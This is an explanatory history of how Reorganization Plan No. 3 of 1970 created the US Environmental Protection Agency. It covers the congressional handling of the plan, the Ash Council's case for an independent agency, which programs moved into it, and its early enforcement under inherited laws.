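A member filed House Resolution 1209, which would have disapproved the plan. The full committee voted almost unanimously to recommend that the House reject the resolution, and issued its report on September 23. The House took up the resolution five days later, with one hour for debate instead of the ten the law allowed. Members who wanted the EPA had to vote "no," as Holifield and Erlenborn both explained.

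The plan could have taken effect without a House vote. Hall asked whether it would have done so if the committee had not acted on the resolution. Erlenborn said it would have, and that Holifield had been fair in giving the House a choice. Hall supported the plan but said, "in principle I disapprove of vetoes in reverse."

The House rejected the resolution to block the plan without a roll call, so the Congressional Record has no vote count. The presiding officer announced that the resolution had failed because it lacked the votes of a majority of the House's authorized membership. That was the test in the original 1949 act, and it required 218 votes in a House of 435. Only 286 members had answered the quorum call earlier that day, so 217 of them could have opposed the plan without stopping it. The test may have been out of date, because the later wording that the Congressional Research Service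 quotes required only that a chamber pass a resolution. There is no sign that the difference affected the result.

Ribicoff's subcommittee reported on September 29, and the Senate passed no resolution against the plan.

Neither house voted to approve the plan, because the law provided no such vote. The House rejected a resolution to disapprove it, and the Senate let the time for disapproval run out. Later accounts often say that both houses approved the plan, an easy mistake because the House Committee on Government Operations titled its report on the disapproval resolution *Approving Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* (1970). EPA's history likewise says that the two subcommittees "approved" the proposal, and does not mention the House vote.

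The Federal Register (1970), the government's daily record of official documents, published the plan on October 6, but publication did not start any waiting period. The plan's last section delayed its effect until 60 days after it would otherwise have become law. Since the plan took effect on December 2, the original waiting period must have ended around October 3, 86 days after Nixon sent the plan. About 26 of those days must have fallen in recesses, which did not count.

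The extra 60 days gave the White House time to find someone to run the agency. Holifield told the House in September that Nixon had not yet announced an Administrator. Nixon named Ruckelshaus in November. The Senate Committee on Public Works held its hearing (*Nomination of William D. Ruckelshaus*, 1970) on December 1, the day before the plan took effect.

### Whether the device was worth having

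The best argument for reorganization plans is speed. Congress said in the 1949 act that reorganizations could happen faster this way than through individual laws. The EPA plan, for example, cleared Congress in less than three months. Blatnik described the rival bill for a department as a preliminary effort that still needed detailed study, and Congress has never made the EPA a department.

Even when a plan moved through Congress quickly, the agency could still be slow to start. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, studied agencies that Carter had reorganized by plan. In 1981 it found that they had struggled to get key officials, staff, money and office space, which distracted them during their critical first year. Dingell had predicted similar problems for the EPA. In 1984 Congress began to require presidents to explain how they would carry out a plan.

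Supporters also argued that a plan avoided fights between congressional committees. Several committees handled pollution laws, and each might have tried to protect its part if the change had come as an ordinary bill. A resolution on a plan went to only one committee in each chamber. But Dingell expected a bill for a new department to go to the same House committee as the resolution, so the plan may not have had much advantage on this point.

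The committees also had less to fight over because the plan left their responsibilities alone. Don Clausen of California asked whether water pollution legislation would stay with the committee that already handled it. Holifield thought it would, since the plan moved functions and not the statutes behind them. Another member had telephoned him with a similar question about her subcommittee's control of fisheries money and got the same answer. The committees kept their responsibilities, so the new agency would have to deal with all of them.

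The more serious objection was that the president was making law. Representative Jack Brooks of Texas argued for years that a plan changed the law without the two things the Constitution requires, approval by both chambers and the president's signature. According to the Congressional Research Service, presidents arguably sent some plans that would not have passed as ordinary bills, and Congress responded by tightening the rules. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case.

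In the EPA's case, Brooks's objection is fair in principle, but the plan shifted little power in practice. It gave federal officials no new authority over polluters, and Congress could still change any of the laws involved. A bill with the same contents would probably have passed the House, since there was little opposition in committee or on the floor.

The ban on amendments was a clearer drawback. Members could ask questions and seek assurances. Holifield, who also chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote to the Office of Management and Budget in August about unfinished radiation studies, including one on radon in uranium mines. Its director replied that the work would continue without interruption. But members could not change the plan. With an ordinary bill, farm groups could have asked for an amendment to keep pesticide registration in Agriculture, and Dingell could have tried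 to add the sewer programs. Under the 1949 act, either would have had to persuade a majority in one chamber to reject the whole agency.

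## Why an independent agency was chosen and what was moved into it

In deciding which functions to move under the 1949 act and where to put them, Nixon relied mostly on the Ash Council's memo of April 29, 1970. He accepted its main recommendation, a new agency outside the departments, but changed several other parts of the design.

### The argument for a separate agency

Douglas Costle, a young lawyer who later ran the EPA, directed the study. The staff interviewed about 180 people and examined pollution programs in 15 departments and agencies, according to the Ash Council's *Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Briefing Book* (1970), a set of draft answers to questions about the plan.

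The argument began with the way pollution moves between air, water and land. A draft of Ash's testimony to Congress, in the Ash Council's *Briefing Book for Roy L. Ash* (1970), includes an example. Several years earlier, officials had started proceedings against a factory over smoke from its stacks. The factory installed wet scrubbers, which wash pollutants out of smoke, and its emissions fell to an acceptable level. But the scrubbers produced sludge, which the factory began emptying into a nearby river, and officials had to start a second case over the river. Ash did not name the factory, so the story is hard to check, but it illustrates well how two offices could each do their job and mostly move the pollution from one place to another.

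Organizing the work by pollutant had a similar problem. A pesticide sprayed on a crop can stay in the soil, remain on the harvested food, wash into a river or get into the air. Some of its breakdown products are more toxic than the original. The Ash Council wanted one agency to trace each contaminant along its whole path, work out people's total exposure to it, and find the best point to stop it.

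The Ash Council's memo also raised concerns about bias. Every department affected the environment while pursuing some other goal, such as health, farming or transportation. If HEW set pollution standards that the Department of Transportation had to follow, it might put health above everything else. Interior might favor natural resources in a dispute that involved farmers or city residents. Bias could make standards too strict as well as too lenient, since HEW might well have been stricter than the other departments wanted. The council thought other departments would question the objectivity of any department that set standards for them.

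The Ash Council also thought that an agency could not set standards well if it did nothing else. It would need research to know whether a standard was sound, monitoring to know whether the standard was working, money to help people comply, and the power to act against those who did not. Costle's staff added a practical reason in the Ash Council's answers for Congress: agencies that had to make quick regulatory decisions could not always get data from other agencies in time.

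Businesses and states would also have fewer offices to deal with. In June 1970, a HEW official gave the example of a utility planning a power plant, which might have to satisfy Interior's water program, HEW's air and solid waste programs, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). Their requirements sometimes conflicted.

Only the argument about bias requires an agency outside the departments. Pollution moves between air, water and land, which is a reason to put the programs together, but HEW could have held them all. The need for research and enforcement is a reason to make the agency fairly large, whether or not it is inside a department.

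The argument about bias has a weakness, because an agency whose only job was pollution control would have a bias of its own. Ash expected members of Congress to ask whether the EPA would simply campaign against pollution and ignore the cost. His draft answer in the Ash Council's papers was that the EPA would have to set reasonable standards, because otherwise other agencies, states and private groups would stop listening to it. The staff also pointed out that existing laws required hearings on proposed standards, and said that the EPA would have economists to study the standards' effects.

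The hearings were a real safeguard, but the appeal to credibility was mostly a prediction. It also fits poorly with how Ruckelshaus, the first Administrator, described the job. In a December 1970 press release quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he said the EPA had no obligation to promote agriculture or commerce, only to protect and enhance the environment. The Ash Council had wanted an agency that took full account of competing economic and social claims. Ruckelshaus described something closer to an environmental advocate, although the EPA still had to follow the procedures in its statutes.

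A separate agency also conflicted with one of the Ash Council's usual aims, having fewer agencies report to the president and settling disputes at a lower level. Ash answered that pollution control was important enough to justify an exception. Nixon also told Congress that he was making an exception to his principle that presidents should not normally create new independent agencies.

### The designs that lost

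The Ash Council listed three alternatives in an appendix to the memo. The largest was a Department of Natural Resources and Environment, which would have combined pollution control with energy, parks, and land and water management. One secretary could then have weighed a dam or a mine against the pollution it caused.

Cabinet members disagreed about the Ash Council's proposal, which at that point was the large department. According to an April 1 memo in the same Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) file as the *Discussion Outline for Use with Roy Ash, Russell Train & John Whitaker*, Housing and Urban Development Secretary George Romney and Transportation Secretary John Volpe had endorsed it. HEW opposed it. Its officials expected pollution programs to lose most arguments inside such a department, because the resource programs were well established and had much more influence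 over the budget. They also doubted that the department would settle many disputes, since a lot of pollution came from activities unrelated to natural resources.

Maurice Stans, the Secretary of Commerce, also opposed the large department, but he did not want a new agency either. He thought the programs could stay where they were if the departments coordinated better. Frederic Malek, the HEW official who met him and wrote the memo, replied that there was little past evidence that this would work. The history of the water and pesticide programs supported his point. Stans also had a stake in the outcome, because Commerce was about to run a council of 50 industry representatives on pollution, and he wanted Commerce to act as a link between industry and the people enforcing the rules.

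The Ash Council's final objection to the large department was the risk of bias, because its secretary would have to set standards for other departments while also promoting the development of resources. The staff used the same argument against simply giving the programs to Interior, since many of Interior's own activities caused pollution. They added that Interior was largely a western and rural department, while much of the pollution was in cities. Nixon still proposed a large Department of Natural Resources in 1971, according to the Congressional Research Service (1972), but by then the EPA already had the pollution programs.

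The second alternative was a new bureau in HEW. The case for it was strong because protecting health was a main reason for controlling pollution, and HEW had most of the medical expertise. HEW's officials warned that health would get less attention if the programs left. They also warned against splitting the programs and leaving only the health research behind, which had been done with water in 1966 and had worked badly.

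The Ash Council's staff answered that health was only one consideration, along with ecology and recreation. HEW was already second in size only to the Defense Department, so a pollution bureau there would have had to compete for money and the secretary's attention. The plan partly addressed HEW's concern by moving the health research that standards depended on to the EPA and leaving basic medical research in HEW.

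The last alternative was a small office that only set standards, either in the Executive Office of the President or as an independent agency. The existing programs would have stayed in their departments or gone to a natural resources department, which would have caused the least disruption. The Ash Council thought the office would be one more coordinating body without the people and money to get much done. The staff added that nobody would treat its standards as authoritative if it had no scientists. It would have to rely on information from departments with their own interests, or hire its own experts and duplicate the departments' work. The Federal Radiation Council, which recommended guidelines but enforced nothing, was already close to this model.

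Some members of Congress wanted a cabinet department instead because they thought it would have more authority. The staff replied that the cabinet did not settle disputes for the president, and that cabinet rank gave no one particular leverage over other agency heads. Train backed a separate agency because he wanted "a clear environmental protection mission that the public could identify with," according to EPA.

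### What Nixon changed

The most important change concerned the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which had existed only since January. The Ash Council wanted the EPA to take over the CEQ's work, so that one body would both advise on policy and run the programs. In the Ash Council's view, the only major difference between the two missions was that the EPA would also need power to set and enforce standards.

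Nixon kept the CEQ in the Executive Office as a small group of advisers. He transferred to the EPA only the CEQ's authority to study ecological systems. This gave the EPA a narrower role than the one proposed by the Ash Council, which wanted it to recommend environmental policy to the president, take the lead in coordinating other departments, and appraise their projects. Nixon kept the job of looking across the whole government in the White House. His EPA would set and enforce standards, do research, give grants and help the CEQ develop policy.

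By July 2, the Ash Council's staff were defending the opposite position from the April memo. They wrote in draft answers that the CEQ was useful largely because it was small and close to the president, and that merging it with the EPA would make it much less useful. The argument is reasonable, but the staff were preparing officials to defend Nixon's plan, so it does not show that Ash and the other members had changed their minds.

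The issue came up again when Nixon had to choose an Administrator. On October 6, Malek wrote to H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, that the White House had tentatively decided to have one person, probably Train, head both the EPA and the CEQ. Malek thought this was a mistake. He argued that the EPA needed a full-time manager to show results by the end of 1971, in time for the 1972 election, and that a joint head would be both prosecutor and judge, because the CEQ was supposed to arbitrate between the EPA and other agencies. He also had doubts about Train as a manager. Nixon named Ruckelshaus a month later and left Train at the CEQ, but the memo does not show whether Malek's advice was the reason.

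The Ash Council had not agreed on what to do with the Environmental Science Services Administration (ESSA), the part of the Commerce Department that included the Weather Bureau. ESSA had 9,056 employees, more than all the pollution programs together. Some members wanted it as a base for the EPA's monitoring. Others thought the EPA could get the data through agreements with Commerce. Adding ESSA without its mapping service would have increased the EPA's staff from 6,000 to about 13,150. All the members agreed that the choice was mainly political and depended on whether the EPA needed the extra size to be visible.

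Nixon left ESSA in Commerce and made it the core of a new National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which he proposed in a separate plan on the same day. ESSA would provide about 70% of NOAA's staff, so keeping it in Commerce meant moving fewer people. The authority to control ocean pollution belonged to the water program and went to the EPA.

The plan also made smaller changes. The Ash Council had wanted to move the environmental work of HEW's bureaus for occupational safety and community sanitation, but the plan left both bureaus in HEW. The plan added Interior's pesticide studies, which were not among the transfers in the April memo.

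### What section 2 of the plan moved

Section 2 of *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* is mostly a list of the legal powers transferred to the EPA's Administrator, along with the official or agency that previously held each one. Another section let the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) decide which employees, property, records and unspent money would move with those powers.

The figures in this table are the Ash Council's estimates for fiscal year 1970. It gave none for the last three rows.

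| What moved | Old home | Main powers | Spending | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Water Quality Administration | Interior | Review state water standards, enforce them, pay for sewage plants | $258.0 million | 2,290 |
| National Air Pollution Control Administration | HEW | Approve state air standards, limit car emissions | $81.4 million | 1,020 |
| Solid waste, water hygiene and part of radiological health | HEW (Environmental Control Administration) | Research, recommended standards, grants | $51.4 million for the whole administration | 1,865 for the whole administration |
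| Pesticide registration | Agriculture | Decide which pesticides companies can sell | $4.3 million | 286 |
| Pesticide limits in food | HEW (Food and Drug Administration) | Set the limits, check compliance, do research | $3.5 million | 82 |
| Environmental radiation standards | AEC | Limit radioactivity outside nuclear sites | $0.5 million | 20 |
| Pesticide studies | Interior | Study effects on fish and wildlife | | |
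| Radiation guidelines | Federal Radiation Council | Advise the president | | |
| Ecological research | CEQ | Study ecological systems | | |

The plan abolished the Federal Radiation Council and the water administration as separate bodies. It also moved several advisory and hearing boards to the EPA, along with a tax-code duty that Congress had created in 1969.

The Ash Council estimated that the merged agency would spend $821 million and employ about 6,000 people in fiscal 1971. That was about twice what the programs in the table spent in 1970, with only slightly more staff. The increase in spending was probably mainly due to the water program's 1971 request, which included Nixon's proposed $4 billion program of grants to build sewage plants. Cities would spend the grants, so the agency did not need many more employees to hand them out. The increase in staff also looks smaller than it was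 because the 1970 figures include some people in the Environmental Control Administration who were going to stay in HEW.

By July the staff were using a higher figure, $1.3 billion. Chuck Elkins, a budget examiner who worked on the plan, told the EPA Alumni Association that the EPA opened with $1.4 billion and 5,800 employees. Water accounted for $1.2 billion of that, so judged by its budget, the new agency was mainly a water program. The April figure was for money the government expected to pay out during the year, and the later ones may include grants for plants that would take longer to build, but none of these sources explains the difference.

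Radiation was the hardest part of the plan to write. A plan could only move functions that already existed, and Elkins recalled that the AEC denied having any specific authority to set environmental standards. It set standards for nuclear plants as a whole and did not separate conditions inside from conditions outside. Elkins and his colleagues agreed with the AEC that the EPA would set limits for the area outside a plant's boundary and the AEC would keep control of everything inside. With no separate statute to cite, Elkins described the function by naming the AEC office that carried it out and the kind of standard involved.

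According to Elkins, the main opposition to the plan came from the nuclear industry's supporters, especially the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Any opposition from the committee was limited, since its chairman, Holifield, managed the House debate in favor of the plan. Elkins admitted that he did not explain the radiation provision very convincingly to Congress. It survived partly because members could not remove it without rejecting the whole plan. Some years later the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work, asked the White House to return the radiation authority. Elkins reminded its officials that the AEC had agreed to the wording, and the EPA kept the authority.

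The EPA would set the limits, but the AEC would enforce them through its licenses. This conflicted with the Ash Council's own argument that an agency setting standards should also be able to act against violators. The council accepted the split because the AEC already had the inspectors and the licensing system.

### What stayed behind, and how the people moved

Costle's staff used a strict test. They moved a program only if the EPA could not do its job without it, and not even then if the EPA could get what it needed by working with the program's existing home. Their answers in the Ash Council's briefing book show how they applied this:

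- **Water and sewer loans and grants** stayed in HUD, Agriculture and Commerce. HUD used them to promote planning and housing goals. The Economic Development Administration in Commerce would probably have ceased to exist without them.
- **Workplace safety** stayed where it was because it required detailed knowledge of each industry and inspections of individual workplaces.
- **Basic medical research** stayed at HEW's National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, which also served doctors and other agencies.
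- **Aircraft engine research** stayed in Transportation. Aircraft produced no more than 2% of air pollution, and the EPA would have had to take on engine development to control it properly.
- **Noise programs** stayed mostly in Transportation because they were small and closely tied to its other work. The staff still expected the EPA to take up noise later.

One of Dingell's main complaints in the hearings was that the plan left sewer programs in other departments. The staff conceded that there was a case for moving them but said the case for leaving them was at least as strong. Leaving them is hard to reconcile with the idea that one agency should deal with pollution as a whole, because the EPA would pay for some sewage works while three departments paid for others, and cities would still have to deal with all four.

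Moving employees was also difficult. About 600 were commissioned officers of the Public Health Service, which had its own ranks and let officers retire after 20 years. Some OMB officials did not want to bring that system into the EPA. Elkins argued that these officers ran much of the air and drinking water work and that losing them would be disastrous, and he eventually won. Congress considered a bill, printed in a House hearing, to let the officers choose to transfer.

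Only about half of HEW's radiation staff were going to the EPA. Elkins recalled that the head of the program, who was staying, and his deputy, who was leaving, took turns picking people, as if choosing teams for a baseball game. They divided the laboratory equipment in a similar way.

The programs remained largely separate after they moved into the EPA. The Ash Council had wanted the agency organized by functions such as research, monitoring and enforcement, rather than by air, water and land. Ruckelshaus created some functional divisions but kept separate offices for water, air, pesticides, radiation and solid waste. He later grouped the five offices under two officials, but never took the final step of abolishing them. According to EPA's history of its early years, Costle had come to see that the separate pollution laws made full integration difficult. In 2013 Elkins said that the programs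 still operated fairly independently, and found this ironic because coordination had been the main argument for the plan.

### The pesticide programs

Pesticides were the clearest example of the problems the Ash Council wanted to fix. Agriculture, HEW and Interior shared responsibility for regulating them, and all three reviewed a product's label before Agriculture registered it. The process was cumbersome, and the departments had different aims. EPA's written history says that Agriculture's pesticide program often worked to thwart HEW's.

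The plan took something from each department:

- From Agriculture, it took the power to register pesticides under the 1947 act, along with a small branch of the Agricultural Research Service and a minor role under the food law.
- From HEW, it took the power of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to set tolerances, which are the limits on residues in food. The EPA could also monitor whether food met them and do related research.
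- From Interior, it took the authority for wildlife studies under a 1958 act, along with one laboratory at Gulf Breeze, Florida.

One agency had to handle both pesticide registration and tolerances (the limits on residues on food) because each depended on the other. A registered pesticide came with a label with instructions for its use, but the government could not watch every farmer. The Ash Council's staff described tolerances as the only real check on whether people followed the label. If tests found too much of a pesticide on food, an agency with both powers could change the permitted uses as well as the limit. Before 1970, the FDA could find the problem, but only the Department of Agriculture could change the registration.

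The departments kept many related functions. The FDA's inspectors continued to look for pesticide residues and take action against unsafe food, because they were already checking the same food for other hazards. The FDA also kept its authority over food additives that were not pesticides. Agriculture continued to enforce tolerances in meat and poultry, study how well pesticides worked, and advise farmers. Interior kept its other wildlife laboratories but offered to let the EPA build next to them.

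Agriculture had no veto over the EPA's decisions, but the staff said the EPA would certainly refuse to register a pesticide if Agriculture found that it did not kill pests. They left the new Administrator to decide whether the three departments should keep reviewing labels.

Under the plan, the department that promoted farming no longer made the final decision on pesticides, which solved the most obvious problem. But the EPA would still depend on Agriculture for evidence about how well pesticides worked, and on the FDA for most of the enforcement in food. Costle's staff had warned that information from other agencies could reflect those agencies' interests, which was one reason they wanted the EPA to have its own researchers. The plan also left the 1947 act unchanged, so the EPA had to judge pesticides under the same legal test that Agriculture had used.

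### What "independent" meant

Nixon and the Ash Council used "independent" to mean that no cabinet secretary with other responsibilities could overrule the EPA's standards, not that the agency would be protected from the president.

*Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970* gives the Administrator no fixed term and sets no limit on the president's reasons for firing them. Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, as Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

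Being outside the departments may even have brought the EPA closer to the White House. There was no secretary between the Administrator and the president, and the Ash Council expected the Domestic Council or OMB, both part of the Executive Office of the President, to settle most serious disputes between the EPA and other agencies.

A case from the EPA's first year shows the difference. In September 1971, a federal judge found that Armco Steel was dumping cyanides and other toxic chemicals into the Houston Ship Channel every day, and ordered it to stop. Armco's president complained to Nixon, and the company said 300 workers would lose their jobs. A White House aide then pressed John Quarles, the EPA's head of enforcement, to propose a 60-day delay. Quarles learned from the EPA's regional staff that Armco had already been planning the layoffs, and EPA officials refused to give way.

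The dispute ended after the *Washington Star* reported that Armco had contributed to Nixon's campaign. The company agreed to install treatment equipment that met the EPA's guidelines. No rule had protected the EPA from the White House. It got most of what it wanted because officials were willing to resist and a newspaper story embarrassed the president. The White House had assured Ruckelshaus that he controlled the agency, but the EPA's history concludes that his control was never absolute.

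Congress can still put a regulator outside the cabinet departments, as Nixon did with the EPA, but in most cases it can no longer stop a president from firing the people who run it. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits on removing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional, and overruled its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*. The ruling lets presidents fire the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). The Court dealt with the Federal Reserve separately.

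## What it meant to begin without an organic statute

Independence from the cabinet departments gave the EPA no extra power over polluters. When it opened on December 2, 1970, its Administrator had only the powers that officials in the old departments had held the day before. No organic statute defined the agency's purpose either, so William Ruckelshaus, the first Administrator, described its mission himself two weeks later. In *EPA's First Administrator on the Establishment of EPA* (Ruckelshaus, 1970), he claimed "a broad responsibility for research, standard-setting, monitoring and enforcement" covering air, water, solid waste, radiation and pesticides. The EPA was responsible for all five fields, but his press release had no legal force, and in some of them the agency could do little more than offer advice and money.

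In the message he sent with *Reorganization Plan No. 3 of 1970*, Nixon told Congress that the new agencies might well need further legislation to complete their powers.

### What the EPA could do on its first day

| Field | Main law | What the EPA could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Water Pollution Control Act of 1948, as amended | Approve state standards, call conferences, ask the Justice Department to sue | Long waits, and little power over waters within one state |
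| Air, from factories and power plants | Clean Air Act of 1963, as amended in 1967 | Mark out regions, approve state standards and plans, call conferences | States set the standards |
| Air, from new cars | Clean Air Act, as amended in 1965 | Set emission limits | Tested only prototypes |
| Pesticides | Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 | Register products, cancel or suspend registrations | Companies could keep selling while they fought a cancellation |
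| Solid waste | Solid Waste Disposal Act of 1965 | Do research, give grants | No control over dumps |
| Radiation | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | Set limits for areas outside nuclear sites | The Atomic Energy Commission enforced them |

The water program had by far the most money, but its enforcement procedure was very slow. According to *Water Pollution Abatement Program* (1972), a General Accounting Office (GAO) review of enforcement in six states, at least 32 weeks had to pass between announcing an enforcement conference and holding a formal hearing. The EPA then had to give the polluter at least another 26 weeks before it could ask the Attorney General to sue, and it could ask only if the polluter was not making a reasonable effort. Even the fastest case therefore took more than a year to reach court.

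Officials rarely got past the conference stage. The 51 conferences held by February 1971 had covered more than 1,300 municipalities and 1,700 industrial plants but had led to just four hearings, none after 1961. When polluters missed their deadlines, officials often reconvened the conference and set later deadlines. At a 1963 conference, officials told 17 polluters to clean up, and none did so on schedule. More than seven years later, seven had finished the work, two had gone out of business, and three had not even submitted preliminary plans.

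The 1965 water act offered a faster route. If a discharge lowered an interstate river below the state's standard, the EPA could send the polluter a notice and go to court 180 days later. The EPA still had to trace the drop in quality to a particular discharge. In four of the states GAO studied, 45% of the polluters on the states' lists discharged into waters within one state. Federal officials generally could not act against them without the governor's consent.

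The air program had copied the conference procedure, with similar results. GAO (1973) counted 11 conferences and one court case in the program's first decade. The case concerned a chicken-rendering plant in Bishop, Maryland, whose smell reached Selbyville, Delaware. Residents had complained since the plant opened in 1955. Officials held a conference in November 1965, a hearing board ordered the plant to eliminate the odors in 1967, and the company challenged the law itself in court. The plant closed in May 1970, when the Supreme Court refused to hear the company's appeal.

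The 1967 air act was supposed to replace this case-by-case approach with state plans for whole regions. HEW had 18 months to mark out the regions, and it assigned five people to the job. By the deadline it had finished 13 of an eventual 247. States had submitted 21 plans by the end of 1970, and federal officials had approved none of them. To staff this work, the air program had taken people from the direct enforcement branch, which shrank from 160 employees to three.

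Pesticide registration was the EPA's strongest inherited power, because no other program it received gave it such direct control over so many products. A company needed the agency's permission before it could sell a pesticide across state lines, and the agency could later withdraw that permission. The EPA therefore did not have to wait for damage, find the source and persuade a state to act.

### Ruckelshaus's first cases

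At his confirmation hearing on December 1, Ruckelshaus told the Senate Committee on Public Works that most pollution laws made the states the main enforcers. He thought states enforced them poorly because they competed for the industries they regulated, and that they would do better with a firm federal agency behind them. He also said he would use every tool the EPA had inherited.

Ruckelshaus began with cities. About a week after taking office, he told a meeting of mayors that the EPA was serving 180-day notices on Atlanta, Detroit and Cleveland for violating water quality standards. The notices, which relied on the 1965 water act, gave the cities six months' warning before the government could take them to court. Cleveland's mayor, Carl Stokes, still accused him of a political attack on cities run by Democrats, according to the EPA's history of its early years.

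GAO describes a case without naming the city, which was almost certainly Atlanta. The state planned to issue an order on December 15 requiring the city to act. Federal officials said they would announce their own notice on December 10, so the state moved its order up to the same day. The city then raised its water and sewer rates to help pay for a treatment plant. A state official said the federal notice had been unnecessary. The notice may have added some pressure, but the state was already acting.

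Ruckelshaus's main tool against companies was section 13 of the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, often called the Refuse Act, which banned discharges made without a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The EPA could refer violations of the act to the Justice Department immediately. The water program had turned to the act in March 1970, when it wanted to stop ten plants from discharging mercury and its own law was too slow.

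The EPA sent the Justice Department its case against Armco Steel in December 1970 and soon asked for action against Jones and Laughlin Steel. In February 1971 the government sued U.S. Steel under the 1899 act over waste from its works in Gary, Indiana, as EPA's *U.S. Files Suit Against U.S. Steel and DuPont in Indiana* (1971) records. The EPA referred 152 cases for prosecution in its first year, most of them about water.

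So the agency's best-known early cases depended on a law that the reorganization plan had not transferred to it. The Army still issued the permits, and the Justice Department decided whether to sue. On December 23, 1970, Nixon ordered the EPA and the Corps to run a permit program together. The Corps would grant or refuse each permit, and the EPA would advise on water quality.

The program collected a lot of information but had difficulty regulating anyone. By the end of October 1971, the Corps had received 19,000 applications and issued six permits. The EPA planned to set specific discharge limits only for the 2,500 or so largest polluters, out of an expected 40,000 applicants. Environmental Law Reporter's *EPA and the Refuse Act Permit Program* (1971) lists three reasons EPA officials gave for not doing more: they were dissatisfied with the studies behind the proposed limits, they lacked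 staff and money, and they doubted that the EPA could lawfully perform functions Congress had assigned to the Corps.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, suggested avoiding the legal problem by having the Corps, which clearly had the authority, issue the standards itself. But this would have returned the decision to an agency whose main business was navigation. In December 1971, a federal court stopped the permits in *Kalur v. Resor*, partly because the government was not preparing environmental impact statements for them.

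The 1899 act also did not cover city sewage or industrial waste discharged into city sewers. Ruckelshaus therefore had a quick procedure for many factories and a slow one for cities, even when both polluted the same river.

### The DDT decision

The cancellation of DDT is a better test of the inherited powers because the EPA made the decision itself, under a law the plan had transferred to it. DDT was a cheap, long-lasting insecticide that accumulated in wildlife. The 1947 pesticide act, as amended, gave the agency two ways to act against it. Cancellation started a process that could end a registration, but companies could keep selling the product until the process ended. Suspension was a more severe step for imminent hazards.

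The Environmental Defense Fund had sued to force the government to act on DDT. According to EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), a court order led the agency to issue cancellation notices for all remaining DDT products in January 1971. In March, Ruckelshaus refused to suspend the products because he saw no evidence of an imminent hazard. Environmentalists suspected political pressure, but EPA's history explains the refusal more simply by the advice he received. The plan had moved the Department of Agriculture's pesticide staff and powers to EPA, and the staff gave him the same advice they had given the Secretary of Agriculture.

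Thirty-one companies that made DDT products asked for a hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972. At the hearing, 125 expert witnesses testified, and the transcript ran to 9,312 pages. On June 14, 1972, Ruckelshaus canceled nearly all the remaining uses, effective December 31. The order did not cover exports, public health and quarantine uses, or a few minor crops, according to EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972). The industry and the Environmental Defense Fund appealed, and a federal court upheld the decision in December 1973.

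The DDT decision was a major one, and the EPA made it without any new power from Congress. But it came near the end of a long decline in DDT use. American use had fallen from about 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million in the early 1970s, as insects became resistant and better products appeared. The Department of Agriculture had already canceled many uses, including those on 50 food crops in August 1970. Most of the remaining DDT was used on cotton. The department might eventually have canceled that use too, although it would have had to rule against some of the farmers it served.

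### The laws that gave the EPA its main powers

Congress passed most of the EPA's important laws between 1970 and 1976.

| Date | Law | Main new powers |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 1970 | Clean Air Amendments | Set national air quality standards, limit emissions from new plants and hazardous pollutants, enforce much stricter limits on cars |
| October 18, 1972 | Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments | Require permits and specific limits for discharges from both factories and cities |
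| October 21, 1972 | Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act | Regulate how people use pesticides, and cover sales within one state |
| December 1974 | Safe Drinking Water Act | Set national standards for public water supplies |
| October 1976 | Toxic Substances Control Act | Require tests of industrial chemicals and restrict dangerous ones |
| October 1976 | Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | Control hazardous waste from production to disposal |

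The 1970 air law made a difference almost at once. It gave the EPA 90 days to finish drawing the regions, and all 247 were in place by March 31, 1971. EPA's list of historical press releases shows that the agency set national air quality standards on April 30 and approved its first state plans in August. States still wrote the plans, but they now had to meet federal standards by fixed dates. An official told GAO that before the 1970 act, the EPA could not require a plan to include anything in particular and had to negotiate each item.

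The law also required carmakers to cut exhaust emissions by 90% over five years. Ruckelshaus refused their requests for more time, which in effect forced them to adopt the catalytic converter, according to EPA's 1990 retrospective. The final reduction for 1975 models was about 85%.

The water law of 1972 corrected the main weakness of the old one. Officials no longer had to prove that a particular factory had spoiled a river, only that it had discharged more than its permit allowed. Environmental Law Reporter's *ELI Concludes Water Act Enforcement Study* names two models for the new system. The Refuse Act of 1899 supplied the idea of a permit with precise duties for each discharger, and the 1970 air law supplied the division of work between the EPA and the states. So the Refuse Act gave Congress something to copy, even though the EPA's first permit program had largely failed.

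Nixon vetoed the water bill because of its cost, and Congress overrode him. He then withheld half of the $18 billion Congress had authorized for sewage plants over three years. In *Implementation of Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972 Is Slow*, GAO doubted that many cities would meet the law's 1977 deadline for sewage treatment.

Stronger laws did not always bring strong enforcement. By January 1973 the government had brought just one court case under the 1970 air law, and GAO found federal and state officials reluctant to use their powers. In Los Angeles, the EPA proposed a charge on more than 90,000 downtown parking spaces that would have reached $450 a year per space by 1976. Businesses and unions protested, Representative John Moss of California proposed suspending the EPA's transportation rules, and the agency backed down.

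### Whether the plan or Congress made the EPA strong

If the plan itself created a strong regulator, enforcement of the old laws should have increased once the EPA took them over. There is some evidence that it did. Federal officials sent the first 180-day notice in August 1969 and had sent only 14 by the end of February 1971, but they had sent 87 by the end of that year. The law had not changed, so the increase must have come from the people using it. GAO also judged federal enforcement more frequent and more forceful after the EPA opened.

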